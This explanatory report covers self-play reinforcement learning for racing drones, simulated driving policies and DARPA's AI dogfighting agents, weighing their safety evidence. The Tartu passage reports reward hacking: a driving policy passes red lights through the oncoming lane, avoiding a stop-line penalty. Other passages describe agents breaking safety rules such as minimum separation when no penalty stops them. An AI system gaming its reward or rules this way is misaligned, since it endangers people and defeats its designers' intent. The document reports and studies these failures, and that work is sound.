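Training against more varied opponents helped with this problem. In the 64,000 races, drones that had trained only against their own earlier copies completed about 80% of the course. Adding the 20 frozen opponents to training raised completion and shortened the average lap from 5.06 to 4.96 seconds. However, the league drones had an advantage in this test because they had already practised against two of the types of opponent it included, those trained alone and those trained together.

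Nobody tested the remaining combination, a varied league without penalties or early endings for collisions. Sophy's results suggest that drones trained this way would be rougher, because Sophy became more aggressive without its penalties even with a mixed group of opponents. Together, the two projects support a more modest claim than Zurich's, that varied opponents help an agent apply a collision penalty in situations the designers didn't foresee, but the penalty gives the agent its reason to avoid collisions.

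Variety also stopped helping as the track became more crowded. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, league-trained policies completed only 56% of the course on average. At least 44% of the drones must therefore have crashed, and more if some completed part of the course first.

### Against a champion

The Zurich team then raced its drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national drone racing champion. The policy flew without any training on real hardware.

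| Race | Policy: share of course completed | Pilot: share of course completed |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% (13 flights) | 100% (10 flights) |
| One drone against the pilot | 100% (5 flights) | 53.3% (5 flights) |
| Three drones against the pilot | 91.7% (12 flights) | 58.3% (4 flights) |
| Four drones, no human | 90.9% (12 flights) | – |

The drones finished ahead of Schaepper in every race but one, when two of them collided and he took second place. In a one-on-one race, a drone and his aircraft also made contact in mid-air. That is a good record for racing, but one contact in nine races would be alarming for machines working near people.

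*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* interprets the pilot's crashes as evidence that humans take more risks under pressure, whereas the drones keep the same safety margins whether ahead or behind. Schaepper agreed that falling behind early pushes a pilot into riskier flying. The drones were probably steady in part because the small reward for rank gave them little to gain by catching up.

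The drones also rarely had to catch up with him. His best lap at full speed took 5.19 seconds, almost the same as the policy's 5.10, but from a standing start his best first lap was more than a second slower. He usually flew behind the drones, where he had to avoid them more than they had to avoid him. The paper makes the same criticism of earlier one-on-one races, in which the machine took the lead and then had little risk of hitting its opponent.

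Whether the drones made these races safer depends on whose crashes count. Schaepper finished every flight when he flew alone, but when he raced the drones he completed, on average, little more than half the course. He said that tightly packed groups were hard to read and to overtake. The drones did well if only their own collisions count, but a designer responsible for everyone in the race would also have to count the crashes of a human trying to keep up.

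The results come from a single pilot who already knew the track from earlier experiments and had two hours of practice before the races. They might have been different against a pilot who was less skilled, flew defensively or tried to confuse the drones. The Pennsylvania drones' three draws show how much an unusual opponent can affect the outcome.

Both drone projects also gave their policies information that few robots have outside a laboratory. In Zurich, 42 cameras measured the position and speed of every aircraft up to 400 times per second, and the Pennsylvania team used a similar system with 25 cameras. The Zurich team added noise to these measurements in training and sometimes hid opponents from the learner. But a drone that relied on its own camera would often lose sight of rivals beside or behind it, and its policy couldn't keep its distance from rivals it didn't know were there.

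## Do driving policies trained by self-play hold up in unfamiliar traffic?

When researchers train simulated cars by self-play, each car is rewarded for reaching its own destination, so all of them can succeed. They compete only for road space, such as when two cars try to enter the same gap in the next lane, or reach a junction together, and one has to wait. A racing drone can gain when its rival crashes, but a driver on an ordinary road gains nothing from someone else's accident and may get stuck behind it.

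This removes most of the reward for harming others. But the cars can still learn conventions about who waits that other drivers don't share, like those that made self-play agents in Overcooked work badly with people. A driving policy that performs very well among copies of itself could likewise perform poorly among unfamiliar drivers.

### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe Gigaflow, a simulator that researchers at Apple built to train driving policies without any recordings of human driving. It produces no camera images. Every road user is a rectangle on a map, and 38,400 of these small worlds run at once on eight graphics processors. Training works like this:

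1. The program places up to 150 agents at random on one of eight town maps, which it stretches, skews or mirrors for variety. Each agent gets a destination and up to three waypoints on the way.
2. One network controls all the agents, from pedestrians to trucks. For each agent it observes the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the position and speed of the 20 nearest road users, but not where they are going.
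3. Every 0.3 seconds the network chooses how to change the agent's acceleration, both forwards and sideways.
4. PPO updates the network from all the agents' experience. The program first discards about 80% of that experience, mostly uneventful driving in which the chosen action made almost no difference.

The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, equivalent to about 9,500 years of continuous driving. The team estimates a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the whole run under $8,000.

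Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driving policy that would not depend on others to cooperate, so they made some of the traffic faulty. Up to 5% of agents occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. The policy did not learn from these agents' experience, but it had to learn to avoid them.

### Reward conditioning

Most of the variety in Gigaflow's traffic comes from reward conditioning, which means giving the policy its reward weights as an input. An agent's reward is a weighted sum

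$$R=\sum_j c_j R_j$$

in which each R_j covers one matter, such as reaching a waypoint, colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or braking uncomfortably. Ordinary training fixes the weights c_j. In Gigaflow, the program draws most of them at random for each agent at the start of each episode and shows them to the network. The network then learns what to do under every combination, so one set of parameters can produce both a cautious driver and a reckless one.

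An agent that collides at v metres per second loses c + 0.1v points, where c varies between agents from 0 to 3. At 10 metres per second, the most reckless agent (c = 0) loses 1 point and the most careful one (c = 3) loses 4. Reaching a waypoint earns 1 point.

An agent has access to its own weights but not to those of other agents, so it can't predict whether an approaching car will stop at the light. It has to drive in a way that works with many kinds of driver. After training, a designer can also choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network.

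These weights are still penalties, so an agent gains by breaking a rule whenever obeying it would lose more reward. The penalty for running a red light is between 0 and 1 point, while waiting delays all later rewards. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a ten-second wait reduces the value of those rewards by about 3%. An agent that expects later rewards worth 3 points would lose about 0.1 points by waiting, so it would gain by running the light only if its penalty were smaller than that. In a two-minute wait it would lose about 1 point, and nearly every agent would gain by running the light. The designers prevented this by limiting red lights to ten seconds in training. They report that the policy also waits at much longer lights in other simulators, and they attribute this to the policy reacting only to the current situation.

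### New traffic, or the same traffic again?

The team tested the trained policy zero-shot in three simulators that other groups had built:

| Benchmark | Other vehicles | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Rule-based drivers, plus scripted events such as a pedestrian darting out | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Rule-based drivers that follow the middle of the lane | 93.8 | 92.2 |
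| Waymax | Rule-based drivers that follow paths recorded from human drivers | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

Gigaflow beat policies tuned or trained for each benchmark, which is good evidence of generalisation. The nuPlan and Waymax maps come from real cities that the policy had never encountered. But CARLA's roads were familiar, since Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues overstate the case when they write that they tested the policy "amidst human drivers". In nuPlan and Waymax, recordings of human traffic determine where the other vehicles start, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) then sets their speed from the distance to the car in front. Each scene also lasts only 8 to 14 seconds.

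In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed them all and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. More than half of the collisions happened because a rule-based car drove into the policy's car, and most of the others because the scene began with two road users already touching. The team was judging its own policy, but it also published videos of the collisions.

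Gigaflow's best-known figure comes from a different test, in which its agents drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. The team compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States, or one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), published the same month, placed the best driving agents trained by reinforcement learning far below these human safety levels.

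In the 3-million-kilometre test, however, all 50 cars in each world were copies of one policy, with weights that put safety first. The team removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, returned the traffic lights to their regular pattern, and had the policy make decisions 15 times a second instead of about three. Each car also treated vehicles as 10 centimetres larger on each side than they were. The result shows that the policy can drive very reliably among careful copies of itself, but provides little evidence about how it drives among unfamiliar cars. Similarly, the racing drones that trained together almost never hit one another but often crashed when flying with other drones.

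### A second attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried the same approach because they want to put a self-play policy in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained two networks on a detailed map of the city, using PufferDrive, a publicly available simulator similar to Gigaflow, and tested them on CARLA and Waymax. The network they studied more, a Transformer, scored 29 out of 100 on the CARLA Leaderboard routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

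Several differences could account for part of this gap:

| | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 6 million | 638,000 |
| Driving experience in training | 9,500 years | 57 years |
| Training maps | Altered versions of CARLA's maps | Tartu |
| Reward for a waypoint | 1 | 0.25 |
| Red-light penalty | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of CARLA Leaderboard routes completed | 97% | 84% |
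| Collision rate in Waymax | 0.43% | 2.20% |

Waymax's maps were new to both policies, yet the Tartu policy collided about five times as often as Gigaflow's, so unfamiliar maps can't be the whole explanation. The Tartu policy's red-light penalty was four times as large as Gigaflow's relative to the reward for a waypoint, so it wasn't too weak by comparison either.

The Transformer's low CARLA score comes more from breaking traffic rules than from crashes. On the CARLA routes, it hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. But it ran a great many red lights, which CARLA penalizes nearly as heavily as hitting another car.

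Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 of these violations. In about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. In Tartu's simulator, where the policy was trained, a car breaks the rule if it touches the line while the light is red. CARLA, where the policy was tested, also requires the car to be fully inside the junction by the time the light changes.

In the other 16%, the car drove round the stop line. The line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so a car can pass the red light in the oncoming lane without a penalty. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets its reward in a way its designers did not intend. On a real street, the car would be running the light and facing oncoming traffic. Sisask and colleagues believe Gigaflow used almost the same penalty, but it ran very few red lights, and they have no explanation for the difference.

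They also reviewed 117 occasions on which the policy ignored a stop sign:

| What happened | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or none that the policy had to give way to | 62% |
| The policy gave way, but stopped before or after the sign | 24% |
| The policy did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the designers chose not to penalise crossing either kind of line. The policy learned to give way only when another car made it worthwhile. Most of the 117 violations were harmless, but about 16 were not.

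### Who gives way?

Sisask and colleagues then built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a line that required its driver to give way. The policy controlled both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of the scenes, the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene.

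The two copies decided who went first by a convention that had little to do with traffic law. A human on the main road expects to have priority and may not slow down, so a record of 63 scenes without a collision would be poor evidence that one of these cars is safe among human drivers.

Reward conditioning cannot fix this by itself. It varies the weights of the terms in the reward, but the Tartu reward has no term for priority at junctions, so no setting of the weights produces a driver that keeps going because it has right of way.

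The policy also relied on other drivers when overtaking. On the CARLA routes it sometimes pulled out despite oncoming traffic. Both cars then braked in time, but neither backed off, and the route ended there. The policy also behaved inconsistently at pedestrian crossings, where the reward did not specifically require it to give way. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians who were waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15% of scenes, and in most of the others it passed behind them without stopping.

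In training data from the same project, cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision is a joint effort, and that one careful driver has limited ability to prevent one. They conclude that cars driven by their policies still collide and leave the road too often for real use.

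### Eight kinds of traffic

The Tartu study changed the map, the network and the reward at once. *BehaviorBench*, a set of tests from May 2026, isolates the effect of the surrounding traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 difficult scenes from recordings of real traffic, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming cars. The policy under test controls one car. The other cars start from their recorded positions, and the researchers run each scene with eight kinds of driver controlling them.

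A scene scores zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and how well the car keeps to its lane. The table gives average scores out of 100 for a policy trained by self-play with PPO, a rule-based planner called PDM, and a hybrid of the two.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | PDM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
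| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 | 59.4 |
| IDM | 46.7 | 24.0 | 48.5 |
| SMART, a network that imitates human drivers | 48.5 | 30.4 | 54.1 |
| Replayed human recordings | 38.8 | 20.6 | 41.7 |
| Reward-conditioned drivers, aggressive | 58.4 | 34.0 | 64.0 |
| Reward-conditioned drivers, normal | 54.1 | 29.6 | 61.1 |
| Reward-conditioned drivers, cautious | 44.3 | 16.5 | 47.6 |
| A mixture of the three conditioned styles | 51.5 | 24.6 | 56.7 |

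The self-play policy scored highest when driving among copies of itself, and its score fell by about a third among replayed human drivers. That drop is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because PDM, which has no training opponents to overfit to, saw its score fall by 29% between the same two kinds of traffic. Replayed cars never react to the cars around them, so they are harder for any policy to drive among.

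Distelzweig and colleagues tested copies of a self-play driving policy saved throughout training. Among copies of itself, the policy almost never caused a collision at any stage. Among drivers simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily as training went on. The gap was even larger for a policy whose reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping. More self-play did not make either policy safer among drivers unlike those it had trained with.

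These runs stopped at 100 billion steps of experience, while Gigaflow trained for a trillion. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that many of Gigaflow's skills became reliable only after 100 billion steps, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from longer training.

Distelzweig and colleagues consider reward conditioning a good solution to the problem because it makes the training traffic behave in more varied ways. They name two practical drawbacks. Gigaflow needed an enormous amount of simulated driving, and designers must choose the range of reward weights to train with instead of tuning the reward. The car under test in their main comparison never uses a reward-conditioned policy, so their support for the method rests mostly on Gigaflow's results.

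One test placed the three conditioned styles among IDM drivers to check whether the weights control behaviour as intended. The aggressive style collided most, as expected, but the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one, perhaps because hesitation in dense traffic confuses other drivers. Similarly, in Tartu, raising the penalty for leaving the road had no further effect beyond a quarter of the maximum weight. A designer who needs to keep collisions under a limit therefore can't just set every weight to its safest value, and has to measure the result.

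### A planner that hands over when it is stuck

The hybrid in the table combines the self-play policy with PDM:

1. PDM proposes 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds. It predicts the next four seconds for each, assuming that every other road user keeps a constant speed and direction.
2. It scores the proposals for safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the best one.
3. If every proposal scores zero, because each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over.
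4. The program simulates the policy's most probable actions for one second each and carries out the one with the best score.

The hybrid beat the self-play policy in seven of the eight kinds of traffic and nearly matched it in the eighth. In a separate set of difficult scenes, it avoided causing a collision 97.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the self-play policy and 91% for PDM.

This reverses the arrangement in S2C, where the learned policy acted and a safety filter stepped in near danger. Here the rules handle routine driving, and the learned policy takes over when the rules yield no acceptable move. The one-second check offers some protection, but it assumes nobody nearby will brake or turn. *BehaviorBench* has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it could not have revealed the rule-breaking that Sisask and colleagues found.

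Other researchers have tried to make the training traffic more realistic. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps and giving all its agents the same dynamics. Gigaflow's pedestrians move like very small cars, so they have to steer and cannot step sideways. *SHRED* (2026) makes a similar criticism and trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own dynamics and rewards.

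Self-play may also matter less than the variety of the traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that controlled one car in mixed simulated traffic during training with versions that also controlled up to ten of the cars around it. Across six tests, the self-play versions did about as well on average and showed no consistent advantage, even though they trained for twice as many updates.

### Staying close to human driving

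If self-play produces conventions that people don't share, one remedy is to pull the policy towards human behaviour during training. AlphaStar's designers did this with a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated human players. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, apply the idea to traffic. They start with a reference model, π_ref, which has learned from recordings to predict how human drivers move. Self-play then maximises

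$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reward r_t covers goals, collisions and leaving the road. The α term rewards the car for actions that a human would probably take. The β term penalises the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

Suppose human drivers brake at a certain junction 90% of the time and drive on otherwise. A policy that does the same has a divergence of 0, one that brakes half the time has a divergence of about 0.5, and one that brakes 10% of the time has a divergence of about 1.8. The penalty grows quickly as the policy moves away from what people do.

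Chang and colleagues compared the results with recorded human traffic. The realism score combines speed and acceleration, distances to other road users, and position on the road. The last column gives the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of several attempts.

| Method | Realism | Distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
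| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART (imitation only) | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K (imitation with further training) | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

Human-regularised PPO, an earlier method, uses only the divergence penalty. Its reference model is simpler and observes only what the car itself can observe, while SPACeR's observes the whole scene. SPACeR's cars also collided and left the road less often than those of the two imitation methods, and its network is about 50 times smaller than CAT-K's.

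Nearly all of the improvement came from the divergence penalty. Adding only the reward for probable human actions left realism at 0.69, about the same as with no anchoring. With the penalty, the designers could even remove the reward for reaching a goal.

The differences in realism look small partly because scores fall in a narrow range. On the 2023 version of the same test, Gigaflow's policy scored 0.62, real human recordings scored 0.72, and a policy that never moved scored 0.50. A higher realism score also doesn't always mean safer driving. Chang and colleagues point out that the test penalised a car for driving safely straight on where the human had turned into a car park. If faulty sensor data make a recorded car appear to crash, a policy scores higher by crashing too.

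Sisask and colleagues suggest adding human data in Tartu because they have found no general rule for deciding whether a driver gave way properly. A model of human driving might teach the policy who usually goes first. But driving habits differ between places, and SPACeR's recordings come from American cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) avoids the need for local recordings by continuing self-play on the new city's map, though the map doesn't show how local drivers treat one another.

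### From rectangles to camera images

All these policies receive the exact positions of nearby road users, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained policies that drive from camera images. Learning directly from images by reinforcement learning would have taken too much computing, so they divided the work:

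1. A small teacher network learns by self-play from exact positions, with reward conditioning as in Gigaflow.
2. A larger student network drives every car in a simulator called Gigapixel, which shows it a simple view from the driver's position, with road users drawn as boxes. In each situation the students reach, the teacher demonstrates what it would do, and the student learns to copy it.
3. The team then retrains only the part of the student that interprets images, using matched pairs of simulated and real pictures. The part that plans the car's path stays the same.

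The student practises in situations caused by its own mistakes, so it can learn to recover from them. A network that only copies recordings of good human driving rarely encounters such situations during training.

Rowe and colleagues tested the student network, trained through self-play, in the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM. It averaged 38.5 points, while the same type of network scored 35.7 when trained on human driving and 38.1 when extra simulated data was added. The gain came from scenes of medium difficulty, where the student scored 51.9 against 34.6 for the basic human-trained version. In the most extreme scenes it did worse, scoring 21.6 against 32.5, and it completed only about half of the route on average. Self-play can therefore replace human demonstrations in this test, but neither approach produced a dependable driver.

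### Has such a policy driven on public roads?

None of these teams reports having its policy drive a car on a public road. Rowe and colleagues write that earlier self-play methods have shown promising transfer to real-world driving, but Gigaflow, which their teacher builds on, was tested only in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that nobody should make claims about self-play policies in the physical world until researchers have dealt with the sim-to-real gap. The Tartu team has not yet deployed its policy.

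The closest case is SuperDrive, a commercial self-driving system for heavy trucks. Its developer, PlusAI, says in its article *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it uses self-play to train the system. The simulated traffic includes trucks and motorways, and PlusAI deliberately makes it harder, for instance by having 60% of the vehicles try to change lanes at the same time. SuperDrive also learns from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving, so it is not a pure self-play policy.

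The main safeguard PlusAI describes is a separate layer called Guardrails, which checks the planner's proposed paths for collisions and other basic violations before the truck commits to one. Other researchers have added similar safety filters to learned policies. The article does not explain how Guardrails predicts other drivers' behaviour, or whether SuperDrive was trained with it switched on. It also does not state outright that a version trained by self-play has driven on public roads, and it gives no crash figures to support its claim that the system's safety is moving beyond human capability.

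PlusAI also writes that cooperative behaviour, such as letting another vehicle merge, emerged without anyone programming it. The Tartu cars cooperated too, but more often than not the car that gave way was the one that should have gone first. Only driving among people can show whether a policy's behaviour suits human traffic. To show with 95% confidence that a policy has fewer police-reported crashes than the American average of one per 829,000 kilometres, a company would need to drive it about 2.5 million kilometres without such a crash.

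## What did it take to put a simulated dogfighting agent in a real aircraft?

Developers have tested self-play driving policies mainly in simulation, but in air combat, learned agents have controlled a full-size fighter jet. They began in a 2020 contest between simulated F-16s, and three years later agents from the same programme flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran both projects.

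### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held a contest to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for the contest around JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly. APL gave the eight teams practice opponents ranging from an aircraft flying straight and level to an agent trained by self-play.

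The simulated aircraft fired no bullets. As Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and within one degree of where its nose pointed. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

$$D=\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

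so a target at 500 feet lost health five times as fast as one at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck. After five minutes the fight was a draw.

The winning agent, Falco, came from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the team trained it using PPO and a simple reward based mainly on the angle and distance to the target. Falco trained against opponents in a league similar to AlphaStar's. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, the league had 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Falco's training took about five weeks and covered 31 years of simulated flight.

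In the August 2020 final, Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4. Falco then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. Lockheed's agent, which Pope and colleagues designed, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

The agents had large advantages over the pilots. The simulator gave the agents the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, without sensor noise. Banger's virtual-reality headset displayed similar information, including his opponent's range and closing speed, but Falco could use the exact figures to control its aircraft much more finely. The simulator also spared Banger, who sat in a chair, the physical strain of hard turns. Darcey agreed that the agent had a great advantage and said the aim was to show that people should take the technology seriously.

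### Tactics that pilots may not practise

In peacetime training, US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take shots from nearly head-on. The simulator had neither rule. DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, told The Aviationist (*Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot*, 2020) that the agents "were violating routinely" both limits. Falco often flew straight at its opponent, fired, and turned away at the last moment.

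Nobody at Heron programmed this tactic. Darcey believes it spread because the agents in the league became so good at conventional turning fights that many ended in draws. Agents that opened with a head-on shot won more often, and Heron kept the winners. The tactic carried a high risk of collision, but the reward Darcey described was for getting a shot, so nothing in the competition selected against it.

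Javorsek welcomed this because a simulator allows tactics too dangerous to try in the air. Banger pointed out that pilots build their habits under the training rules, and that Falco exploited those habits. In a real war the rules would not apply. The 5–0 score came from a match between an agent trained without safety rules and a pilot who had spent years obeying them.

The teams had to teach their agents one limit, the hard deck, which is the minimum altitude allowed in the fight. Earlier versions of Heron's agent hit it in almost half of defensive situations, so Heron made avoiding it a priority for the final. In the last fight, Banger took the combat down towards the hard deck, but Falco stayed above it.

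Lockheed's agent learned about the floor through its reward. A network called the policy selector chose ten times a second between three simpler policies, one trained to stay behind the opponent and two trained to shoot. All four networks received a penalty that depended on the altitude h in feet:

$$r_{\text{deck}}=-\frac{4}{1+e^{(h-1300)/20}}$$

The penalty was negligible at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200, so the agent lost points well before it reached the floor. But the selector could also earn up to 5 points for holding the opponent in its sights, so doing that at 1,200 feet could still earn it a net reward of about 1 point.

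The version that Lockheed submitted never hit the deck in 300 test games. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would be disastrous for an air force, though fine in a contest. Three other versions shared a slightly different set of simpler policies. The one whose selector had no altitude penalty hit the deck three times in 300 games. Of the two with the penalty, one hit it three times and the other never did. The selector's penalty therefore made no clear difference, probably because the simpler policies had already learned to avoid the deck.

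### A test aircraft instead of cheap drones

Pope and colleagues also found that the agent was sensitive to tiny numerical errors. When they ran identical networks on a different type of graphics processor, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, so these differences accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. Training with rounded numbers solved the problem. A real jet differs from JSBSim by far more than a rounding error, and the team left that gap for later work.

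The next programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), was supposed to move in stages from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. Darcey planned to start with cheap drones because Heron expected to crash them. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme skipped the drone stage and saved a year or more. It used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School had modified for experiments.

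The X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft, so engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and flight either by retraining the agent to suit the aircraft or by changing the aircraft's response to suit the agent.

Agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights in that campaign, which ACE shared with an Air Force project on longer-range combat. ACE's agents fought simulated opponents, so a misjudged pass could not cause a collision. DARPA reports no major problems. It mentions "some differences" from the simulated results but does not describe them.

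Flights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is four times the minimum separation that Falco routinely violated in the simulator.

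Kohler also reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. He does not break the figure down, so it could include changes to the agents, the aircraft's control software and the connections between them. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the developers retrained the AI daily, and that engineers updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the new version the next morning.

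### Who enforced the limits?

The rules for the real flights were much stricter than those of the contest:

| Limit | 2020 contest | X-62A flights |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | 1,000 feet; crossing it lost the fight | 10,000 feet |
| Separation | None | 1,000 feet |
| Stress on the airframe | No rule | Rules added before live flights |
| Response near a limit | The agent had to avoid it | Separate software or a pilot could take over |

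The altitude and separation limits come from Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, which lists them among the "knock-it-off" criteria. In air combat training, "knock it off" is the call that ends an engagement. The third row comes from Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024). In that article, ACE's later manager, Ryan Hefron, said that agents could exceed the F-16's structural limits in the simulations where they had beaten human pilots. The developers added rules against this shortly before the live flights, and the Test Pilot School let an agent fly only after it had shown it could routinely fly safely.

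The public accounts don't make clear how the agents learned these rules. The developers may have used penalties, as Lockheed did for the hard deck, or ended simulated flights at the first violation. Either way, a learned rule can fail in situations that training didn't cover.

A separate system, rather than the agent's training, enforced the aircraft's own limits. According to The Air Current, this system was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. The designers of the X-62A's AI upgrade left this system unchanged. An official quoted by Edwards Air Force Base said the trips let one team alter an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. Without them, every new version would have needed far more checking before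 it flew.

A safety trip ends the agent's control, whereas S2C's safety filter lets the policy continue after a correction. This makes the trip simpler, but someone on board must be able to take over.

The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would have met in just over a second. A pilot can do little in that time, so the separation limit and the gradual build-up probably did more than quick reactions to prevent a collision.

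### Did the 2020 agent fly?

All four developers DARPA names for the December 2022 flights had a link to the 2020 trials. EpiSci and PhysicsAI had competed, APL had built the simulator and the practice opponents, and Shield AI bought Heron in 2021.

The closest link is to a later flight, in May 2024, when Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A with a safety pilot behind him. DefenseScoop (2024) calls the Shield AI agent on that flight "a direct descendant" of Heron's winner, Falco. This could mean that Shield AI trained Falco's network further, or that it kept the training software and started a new network, but the public record does not show which.

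ACE did not show zero-shot transfer. The flown agents had to obey limits that Falco never faced, including a separation limit that Falco's best-known tactic, the close head-on pass, would have broken. Their developers also retrained them between flights. At most, ACE reused a skill with further training, and it may have reused only the training method.

People outside the programme also don't know how much of the agent's fighting skill survived the move from simulation to a real aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights because the results are classified. An agent could have stayed within every limit by flying cautiously and losing, as the most careful robot did in the touchdown game.

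The safety evidence is also limited. Kohler's statement covers the pilots' switch in the dogfights but includes no count of automatic safety trips. Even if all 21 flights had passed without any intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% per flight. The developers also kept retraining the agents, so the flights don't form a safety record for any one policy. Nearly all the evidence comes from the agencies and companies that ran the tests. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) covers Kendall's flight for the Associated Press, but an outside account of one flight can't supply the missing data.

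ACE let developers test unproven policies on a full-size jet because the safety of each flight did not depend on the policy alone.

### From one test jet to a fleet

Later tests removed some of the advantages the agents had in 2020, when the simulator gave Falco its opponent's exact position. DefenseScoop reports that in one series of tests, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights using live data from an infrared sensor.

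Another project, Have Remy, trained an agent to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin claims that training took hours and used billions of simulated missions (The Aviationist, 2026). Students at the Test Pilot School also assessed software that monitors how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. It could warn of a sim-to-real gap before the aircraft reaches a limit, but Lockheed's announcement is weak evidence of how well it works.

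In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the regular fleet, one of several modified under the VENOM programme. The modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to develop agents for fights between several aircraft beyond visual range, where information about the enemy is much less certain than in a dogfight. Programme manager James Valpiani acknowledged that many hard questions remain about how such agents will perform and whether people can trust them.

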